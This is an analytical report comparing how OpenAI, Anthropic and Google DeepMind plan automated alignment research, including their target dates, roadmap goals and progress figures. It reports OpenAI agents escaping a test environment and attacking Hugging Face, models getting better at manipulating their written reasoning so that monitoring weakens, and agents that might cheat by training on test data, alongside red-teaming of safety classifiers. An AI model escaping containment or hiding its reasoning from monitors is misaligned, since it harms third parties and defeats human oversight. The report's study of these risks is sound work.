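# Developers' plans for automated alignment research compared: tasks, dates, resources and success criteria

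## What automated alignment research is and what a plan for it can state

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them closely. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a substantial part of that work, from running experiments to proposing ideas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have all written publicly about using AI in this way. They differ in how much they say about what they will do, when, and with what resources.

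Much alignment research deals with everyday failures. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user who wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together. Researchers call this sycophancy. To reduce it, they write a few hundred conversations of this sort, count how often the model drops the correct answer, change its training, and count again. Another failure is hallucination, such as when a model summarizes a document and adds a claim that the document does not support. Researchers also attack their own models, which they call red teaming. They might disguise a harmful request as role-play, for example, and note which disguises get past the model's refusals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists these weaknesses among ten common alignment failures, alongside deception (the model states something it knows to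 be false) and reward hacking (the model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

Other work prepares for AI systems more able than the people who supervise them. Nobody can experiment on such systems yet, so researchers use a weak model in place of the human and a stronger one in place of the future system, and look for ways the weak "teacher" can still train the strong "student" well. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026) tested whether Claude, the company's AI model, could develop, test and analyze alignment ideas for this problem by itself.

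Chen and colleagues did the same with the ten failures, using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried. It picks a method and writes a short paper on it before seeing any result, so that it cannot fit its explanation to the result afterwards. Another AI system reads the code and blocks it if the agent is cheating, for instance by training on the test questions. The agent then trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the outcome. This loop repeats for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers chose these failures partly because public tests for them already existed, so the result covers the part of alignment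 research that is easiest to score.

### Why developers want AI to do it

One reason to automate alignment research is money. Chen and colleagues estimated that running one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Speed is a more important reason, because AI is already changing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, though it cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such counts. Developers expect this to lead toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If capabilities research speeds up while alignment research keeps its old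 pace, companies will build systems faster than they learn to make them safe.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reasons similarly and expects researchers to see new risks coming in time, provided that safety research accelerates along with the rest of AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope recursive self-improvement will itself produce a breakthrough in safety, while many AI safety experts fear it.

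AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, raised this worry in a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. He wrote that most of the time in experimental alignment work goes into the same things as in ordinary machine learning, so by the time an AI system contributes much to alignment, machine learning research may already be automating itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe another difference in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers lack that loop, because they want to know whether a deployed model will do harm and cannot safely deploy it to find out. So automation may well widen the gap it is supposed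 to close between capabilities and alignment research, unless a developer deliberately steers it toward alignment.

### OpenAI's 2022 statement

The idea entered company plans in August 2022 with OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. It named three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, to help people evaluate AI, and to do alignment research. Nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and Leike, Schulman and Wu thought finding one would be very hard. They proposed instead to build a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can" and would work with people to align its successors. Human researchers would gradually spend less time producing research and more time reviewing research done by AI.

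This depends on reviewing research being much easier than producing it, which OpenAI said it believed. It also depends on a fairly narrow system being enough, one with human-level ability in the relevant fields that would be easier to align than a general system. OpenAI conceded that this second assumption might fail because the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment. Bowkis and colleagues dispute the assumption about reviewing. They argue that human judgment is systematically wrong on many alignment questions, and that AI systems that learn from human approval will make the mistakes human reviewers tend to miss.

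Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, disagreed with OpenAI's method but thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had stated it publicly. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

### Four things a plan can specify

Here, a "plan" is any public statement by a developer of what it intends to do about automated alignment research, whatever the document's title. A plan can specify the tasks AI systems will do, the dates by which they will do them, the resources the developer will commit (staff and computing power, or "compute"), and the success criteria, which are results stated in advance that would show the work had achieved its aim. The sentences in this table are invented examples that show one promise at three levels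 of precision.

| | Vague | Middling | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "AI will help with our safety research." | "AI will run our experiments on deception." | "AI will propose, run and write up experiments on stopping a model from lying under pressure. Staff will choose the questions and decide which methods we use." |
| Dates | "We will automate this work as models improve." | "We will automate this work in the next couple of years." | "AI will do this work without human help by June 30, 2027, and we will publish by July 31 whether it did." |
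| Resources | "We will invest heavily in this work." | "A dedicated team will have substantial compute." | "In every quarter of 2027 this work will get 40 full-time staff and at least 10% of our research compute, and we will publish both figures." |
| Success criteria | "This work will make our models safer." | "Our models will do better on honesty tests." | "The model will lie in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations on a test that an outside body writes and runs. If it does not, we will not use the method." |

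A simple way to grade a sentence from a real plan is to ask whether an outsider could later show it to be false. No one could do that with a promise to "invest heavily". The answer for the middling sentences depends on how generously one reads them, since two people and a modest budget might pass as a dedicated team with substantial compute. The precise sentences leave little room for that. For resources, it also matters that the figure is a share, because a company whose total compute doubles every year could use more compute for alignment each year while the share falls.

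Chen and colleagues supply a real case of a precise success criterion. For each test they compute how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covers:

(new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five tests of the same failure, so a method that leaves any one test at its starting level gets zero. Methods that clearly damage the model's general ability are disqualified. An outsider could check every step. But the tests are proxies, so a developer could honestly meet a precise criterion and still be wrong about safety. Bowkis and colleagues stress that researchers must still judge what a good score on a proxy implies about a far more capable system.

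By this measure, OpenAI's 2022 statement is mostly vague. Its tasks cover all of alignment research, with AI systems expected to "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better techniques. It gives no date, since OpenAI did not know when its models would be capable enough to contribute meaningfully. It assigns no staff or compute, and OpenAI pledged compute only in 2023. Beating human researchers is a success criterion of sorts, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure the comparison. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a post of January 2023, makes much the same criticism, using a management checklist that requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It found no answer in the plan to when, or by what criteria, OpenAI would move from human feedback to AI-run research. One reader replied that OpenAI could equally have still been working out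 its plan and had shared what it had. That seems a fair defense for 2022, when the models could not yet do the work and any date would have been a guess, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's researchers hand work to agents every day.

### Commitments, targets, expectations and triggers

Even a statement as precise as "AI will do this work by June 30, 2027" could be a binding promise or only a hope or a forecast. A reader who confuses these will misjudge what has happened when the date passes. Anthropic's documents contain clear examples of each.

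A commitment binds the speaker to an action even if it later prefers another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A target is a goal with a date that the speaker hopes to meet and may revise. Anthropic lists its targets publicly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One is to have, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attempted misuse of its models with little or no human involvement. An expectation is a forecast that the speaker does not promise to fulfill. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. A trigger is an observable condition that sets off a stated action. For example, if Anthropic determines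 that its models could significantly help expert teams make biological or chemical weapons deadlier than past pandemics, it will extend its existing protections to more uses of the models.

Real statements often combine these. Anthropic once attached expectations to a target, giving "high confidence" that it would achieve most of an alignment goal and "moderate confidence" for the parts that required looking inside a model's workings. Triggers can also carry commitments, and the strength of the commitment then depends on how the condition is worded. Anthropic will delay development if it has a model able to automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. OpenAI's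 equivalent in *Research acceleration* is looser. Whenever OpenAI finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond "appropriately", which may include slowing or stopping. An outsider could not check either the condition or the response.

Even careful readers confuse these categories. The Information reported a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that OpenAI would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI describes the same date as a goal. If OpenAI had missed the date, a prediction would have been a bad forecast, while a goal would have raised the question of what OpenAI had failed to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's commitments are hardly commitments, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what a good argument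 is. "We need new words for things," he writes. He has a point about the conditions that Anthropic judges for itself, but not about the risk reports, because anyone can see that Anthropic has broken its commitment if six months pass without one.

### Where such statements appear

The same sentence carries more weight in some documents than in others, depending on who must approve changes, whether readers can see them, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

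Safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, rank highest on all of these. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic logs every revision and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Still, the framework is voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. Anthropic handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

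Roadmaps are easier to change. Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap "not hard commitments", though it grades itself on them in public and keeps the old versions. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic itself says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped develop the first policies of this type in 2023, explains why embarrassment might be enough. He wanted the policies to make companies move urgently on safety, and he thinks that never required ironclad promises.

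A research agenda such as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is the best source for how a company's scientists think about a problem. This one, for example, describes automation as a way for Google DeepMind to accelerate alignment research "rather than as the primary aim". Agendas rarely give deadlines, though. Unlike an agenda, a company post, such as OpenAI's of 2022 and 2026, states the company's official position, but the company can stop following it without announcing a change.

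Interviews and personal posts by staff are not binding. Karnofsky, for example, says his account of the policies' original goals reflects only his own thinking. But staff can be more candid there than in official documents about what people inside a company expect. A date first mentioned in conversation carries more weight if the company later repeats it in writing, as OpenAI did with the date Pachocki gave.

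## OpenAI: public target dates for an automated researcher

In a public presentation in October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher would be able to carry out larger research projects on its own. Altman repeated both dates on X and added that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". He wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but that the public should know about it because the possible effects were so large.

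### Why OpenAI publishes dates and wants one system for both kinds of research

OpenAI gave about eleven months' notice of the intern and more than two years' notice of the researcher. Altman admitted that OpenAI might fail, so these dates are targets rather than commitments. Publishing them still gives outsiders time to prepare, and if OpenAI misses a date, they can compare what it had hoped for with what it had built.

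OpenAI has also reported on its progress, including results that make its agents look weak. In September 2026 it argued that governments should require AI companies, including itself, to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it plans to keep reporting even without such a requirement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that popular AI forecasts run far ahead of what agents can do inside AI companies. He credits OpenAI with setting the bar for transparency and criticizes Anthropic for publishing less. The fact that a skeptic could build his case from OpenAI's own numbers is good evidence that its reporting has substance.

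OpenAI does not plan a separate system for alignment. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," OpenAI wrote in September. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) had already explained why. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They argue that alignment is also a hard research problem, so OpenAI's staff will need AI systems working alongside them to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives if they are to make fast progress.

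In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives two further reasons to think that one system can serve both purposes. First, concrete advances in alignment have usually come along with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was key to the early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, became possible only when OpenAI learned to train models that reason at length. Second, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that researchers will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, delaying the automated researcher would also delay a company's best tool for alignment.

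He also says that OpenAI steers its research toward RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. It could make its models better at mathematics research, for example, but it gives priority to RSI and automated alignment research, which it considers more urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to this choice and argues that it would be better for AI to be worse at RSI and better at mathematics or medicine. The commentary also points out that RSI and an automated alignment researcher look like very similar points in the development of the technology. This is a drawback of OpenAI's approach, because if one system does both jobs, OpenAI cannot finish the alignment researcher first and then decide whether to pursue RSI.

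Pachocki writes that the current path leads to automated AI research, and that people must either steer it so that alignment keeps up or coordinate to slow it down. He favors doing both, and does not claim that the field as a whole should speed up.

### From a "true" researcher to a "significant fraction" of research

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date since October 2025 but has described what it expects by then in several ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that at the presentation Pachocki spoke of a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects. Altman called it a "true" automated AI researcher. In March 2026, Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described the 2028 goal as a full research system made up of many agents. Pachocki described it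 as "a whole research lab in a data center".

Three months later the wording was much softer. Altman and Pachocki described an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research", working "in tandem with our own researchers". Building an automated AI researcher was still the first of OpenAI's three goals, but they now defined this researcher as a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate" research while staying steerable and accountable. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

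In October OpenAI gave the date as a target, and in June it gave it as an expectation, hedged with "may". The milestone also changed, from a fully autonomous researcher to AI doing a "fraction" of the research. A company could have a fully autonomous researcher that does only 2% of its research because it costs too much to run, or it could hand half its research to AI without having any system that can finish a project alone. OpenAI might even claim that it has already met the June version, depending on how it measures a "fraction", since by August its agents were running for more hours than its research staff worked.

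In September OpenAI again described its goal as a "researcher". It reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" and said that this researcher would work under human supervision. In its November update, OpenAI wrote that its reporting on RSI "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement two months earlier that OpenAI focuses its research toward RSI, unless "full RSI" differs from the kind OpenAI is working toward. OpenAI has not explained how the two differ.

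OpenAI may have made these changes because it concluded that a researcher working without people would be unsafe, which would be a good reason to require less autonomy. Supervision also allows a good deal of independence, since a junior scientist who runs her own projects still has a supervisor. But the vaguer wording makes the target easier to meet and leaves readers to interpret it for themselves. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and need less human input. That is close to the October version, but someone who had read only the June document would expect much less. OpenAI defined the intern before declaring it finished. The researcher needs a definition too, or in March 2028 OpenAI and its critics could disagree about whether the same system meets the target.

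### What OpenAI counted as a research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had already reported the "few days" standard in March, but he had described the intern as autonomous. OpenAI did not say whether the system ran on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

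Most of the evidence concerned how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August the ratio had reached the 3.1 to 1 already mentioned, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day a person worked. Kahn describes this as three days of "research output", which overstates it, because an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. The median researcher also used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, but spending doesn't measure output either.

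Other figures relate more directly to research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what they wrote.

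The figures most relevant to the definition are the agents' success rates. OpenAI had an AI system review its researchers' agent sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

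A good human intern needs direction too, so these interventions do not disqualify the system. But whether it qualifies depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. With enough correction, almost any capable agent can finish a task of several days, even one that might fail at a one-day task without help. OpenAI did not say how much help is too much, or what share of multi-day tasks an intern must finish. The success figure it singled out covers tasks of at most one working day, well short of "a few days".

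OpenAI also judged its own progress toward its goal, using its own data and an AI system as the grader. It described the measurements as preliminary and disclosed that it counted people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers, and that it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving out those sessions matters particularly for alignment, because it is often harder to tell whether a method has made a model more honest than whether a training run crashed. The excluded sessions may well include many of the tasks for which people most want to know how good the agents are.

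### The November 2026 update

OpenAI published a longer report on November 18, 2026, this time counting the tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn what agents are good at and assign them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

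The rate varied widely by type of task. The first, third and fifth figures in this table come from OpenAI's summary, and the others come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
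| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The environments row is the closest to alignment research. For example, a researcher may test whether a model cheats by building a simulated office where cheating is possible and tempting. Agents built such training and evaluation environments without help less than a third of the time.

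At a success rate of 80%, Naam calculates, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His figure allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so it is more favorable to the agents than the raw data. A researcher who wanted that success rate would have to divide a three-day project into dozens of small pieces and check each one. Eighty percent is a high bar, and people often give interns work that fails more than 20% of the time. But the gap between 16 minutes and a few days suggests that the September definition left much of the work to the human director.

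OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In one small survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to working with both a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, Infobae reported. In another, OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The same researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone can build on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* described the problem as work that looks finished but can contain mistakes that people must correct.

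By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, about eleven times as much as in May. That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for every researcher. OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 is not directly comparable because OpenAI calculated it per day of human labor.

If all this activity were greatly accelerating research, better models should eventually appear faster. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch measured 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The difference is modest, the two versions use different tests, and OpenAI's models score higher on the internal version than on the original. The best available evidence therefore shows that OpenAI's research staff have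 changed how they work, but it does not yet show a large speed-up in their output.

### The dates cover a capability and no alignment result

OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target by building a system that does AI research, without showing that the system's alignment work is sound or that this work has made OpenAI's models safer. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to solve the central problem of alignment within four years. The current targets set no date for solving it.

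OpenAI fills this gap by claiming that an automated AI researcher can also work on alignment. That is probably true, since the same system could run both kinds of experiment. But it may not be equally good at both, and OpenAI's November interviews give a small piece of evidence that it would not be. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that OpenAI released the same day, researchers who work on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) said that they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every important idea they named, both for that model and for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reported. A few interviews about two models cannot establish a trend, but they point toward what Jan Leike feared in 2022, that AI would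 contribute to capabilities before it contributed much to alignment.

OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It also said that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and that it expects more capable systems may be harder to monitor. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has mainly relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to check its models, and that it avoids training the written reasoning directly so that a model has no incentive to hide things there. He reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have also become much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. Pachocki hopes to recover some of the lost ability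 to monitor models, for instance by training monitors that look directly at a network's internal activity.

People would have to judge whether an AI alignment researcher's findings are honest, and monitoring, the tool they would most like to use, is weakening before the researcher exists. OpenAI has not given a date for a working monitoring method, which would therefore be at least as informative as its date for the researcher.

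OpenAI has stated conditions for going further, but without dates or tests. An earlier post, *AI progress and recommendations*, said that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki goes further and wants confidence in safety to limit the scaling of AI systems before deployment, with shared safety bars enforced by outside auditors or governments. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the essay appeared on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how much work machines now do for its researchers. Kahn finds a circular argument in the essay, because Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training smarter models is the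 need to defend against other AI. Pachocki warns that defense must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he doesn't say how anyone would know when it had.

The summer of 2026 first tested what OpenAI does when safety and speed conflict. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which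 offset about 85% of the drop and left the total almost unchanged. OpenAI concluded that researchers will put compute to other uses when new controls restrict one model. It recommended that people who debate the pace of AI also discuss where such compute should go, but did not report how much of it had gone to alignment.

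## Anthropic: dated safety goals that are published, graded and revised

OpenAI has published target dates for an automated researcher, while Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives target dates for safety work. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required a roadmap with goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic runs experiments on automated alignment research, but the roadmap has never included a goal for it.

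### Why Anthropic publishes goals that it may change

Anthropic's main argument for the roadmap is that published goals will, it hopes, act as a "forcing function", pushing its own staff to do work they might otherwise put off. Many of the goals require cooperation between departments with different managers. For example, a security team might want a central record of every training run, but the engineers who train models have their own deadlines, and keeping records slows them down. If the company has said publicly that the records will exist by January 1, the engineers' managers have a reason to make time for them. Anthropic believes that its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect when the company introduced its "ASL-3" protections against model theft and against the use of its models for chemical or biological weapons.

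Anthropic also hopes that other developers will publish goals that it can learn from. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how voluntary practices of this kind could lead to regulation. If many developers already use a safeguard, or agree that it matters, a government can require it more easily, even if no company has bound itself to it.

Anthropic may revise a goal because it has learned more about how to reduce a risk, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't carry them out. Outsiders will find that rule hard to check, because a team that misses a deadline has usually been working on something else, and the company can nearly always describe the miss as a change of priorities. Outsiders can still check whether the change appears in the log. Anthropic logged twelve changes between April 2 and October 19, 2026, including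 the correction of a mistyped date.

### What the roadmap contains

Each goal has a target date and falls into one of four areas: security (theft, sabotage and manipulation of Anthropic's models), safeguards (people using the models dangerously), alignment (harm the models might cause on their own) and policy (what Anthropic proposes to governments).

Anthropic stated how confident it was in some goals. It was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on customer data by April 2026, but had only "moderate confidence" in a red-teaming goal because it had a likely method in mind but could not predict how the research would go. These statements help readers interpret a miss, which may just be bad luck if the goal was risky but probably reflects bad planning if the company was nearly certain of meeting it.

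Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its goals, leaving out details that would reveal its intellectual property or help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full text, and since April 2026 Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Only people who work for Anthropic or help govern it can therefore notice if the company quietly weakens a redacted part of a goal.

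Anthropic's archive page, *Previous goals* (2026), contains the wording of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped. The table shows what happened to them.

| Former goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed March 29; no follow-up goal |
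| Finish the first phase of a mock secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | None | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Completed, in Anthropic's judgment, by a framework it published in June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired October 19 |
| Build internal red-teaming that equals or beats outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6 |

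For the two goals due in April, Anthropic only had to choose projects and write a report. The red-teaming, security and alignment goals were harder, and each had a different outcome.

### A goal finished early and a goal postponed

The red-teaming goal is the best evidence that the roadmap can work. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past its protections. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in them at least as well as all the bounty participants together. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and equaled it in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while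 the bounties took weeks or months.

Anthropic chose the comparison in advance, and its system could have done worse than people. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published results cover only biological ones. They also compare only the best attack on each question, so they do not show whether the system finds as wide a variety of weaknesses as hundreds of people do. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, and planned to publish a fuller account. The result is relevant to automated alignment research because it shows that AI can take over a piece of safety work when a company has a human score to compare it with.

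The postponed goal was one of the moonshot projects, a small prototype of how Anthropic's research would run under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside. The first phase was to list the components needed and estimate their costs. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30. It had given the resources to a broad set of ordinary security improvements, due in July 2027, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

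By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was using them to test how much the restrictions would slow down its work. It had put little effort into the matching physical security, which the goal also mentioned. It now planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it seems to have become less skeptical. The log records the delay, the reason for it and the part that Anthropic left undone.

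### The retired alignment goal

The roadmap's only goal under alignment was "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The Constitution describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and the principles it hopes Claude will follow. Anthropic planned to keep the public text current and to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect. It would also assess its models' behavior, partly through interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). It would test these assessments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned.

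Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of an internal update. In July, it changed the wording, in what it called a clarification, so that the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the updated text, which may be much later.

Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after the target date. It said it had kept the Constitution public and up to date, reported how well each model it assessed complied with it, and included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards, the documents that describe new models. It said it had also tested its arguments on model organisms and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

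That shortfall matters because these tests are part of Anthropic's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". One of the four supporting arguments is based on the company's experience with adversarially designed training, and that argument alone supports only "somewhat unlikely".

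Anthropic also stopped routinely checking its training data. The check had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and when Anthropic recently repeated it on another sample, it again found nothing. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a check that takes effort, but the same result could mean that the check was too weak to notice a problem. Anthropic could find out by hiding bad examples in the sample and counting how many the check caught, much as it tests its assessments on model organisms. It does not mention such a test in its log entry.

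Anthropic said it wanted more time to reflect on "which goals are most effective for alignment" and promised to publish more of its thinking. Unlike the red-teaming goal, the retired goal mostly described practices, so Anthropic could have carried out all of them without learning whether Claude had become any better aligned. Replacing it with a goal based on measured results would be an improvement. By November 24, however, Anthropic had not replaced it, and had kept only the promise to update the public Constitution.

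### No goal for the researchers Anthropic expects

Anthropic retired its alignment goal only a few months before early 2027, when it thinks AI could first plausibly automate the work of top research teams. This forecast covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027. Its list still includes "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution", although it has retired the goal they belonged to. It may well continue the audits, but it no longer has a public date or standard for them.

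GovAI explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap when its models reach the policy's threshold for automated research. As long as the roadmap has no alignment goal, that commitment requires little alignment work.

The closest remaining goal is to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, and AI systems that search those records for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". If Claude did much of the research, this system might catch an agent that had tampered with an experiment, but it would not show whether an honest agent's conclusions about alignment were correct. Anthropic has no goal for the research itself, so it has set no date by which Claude should take over any part of alignment research and has not defined what result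 would count as success.

### The measures of November 2026 and the policy proposals

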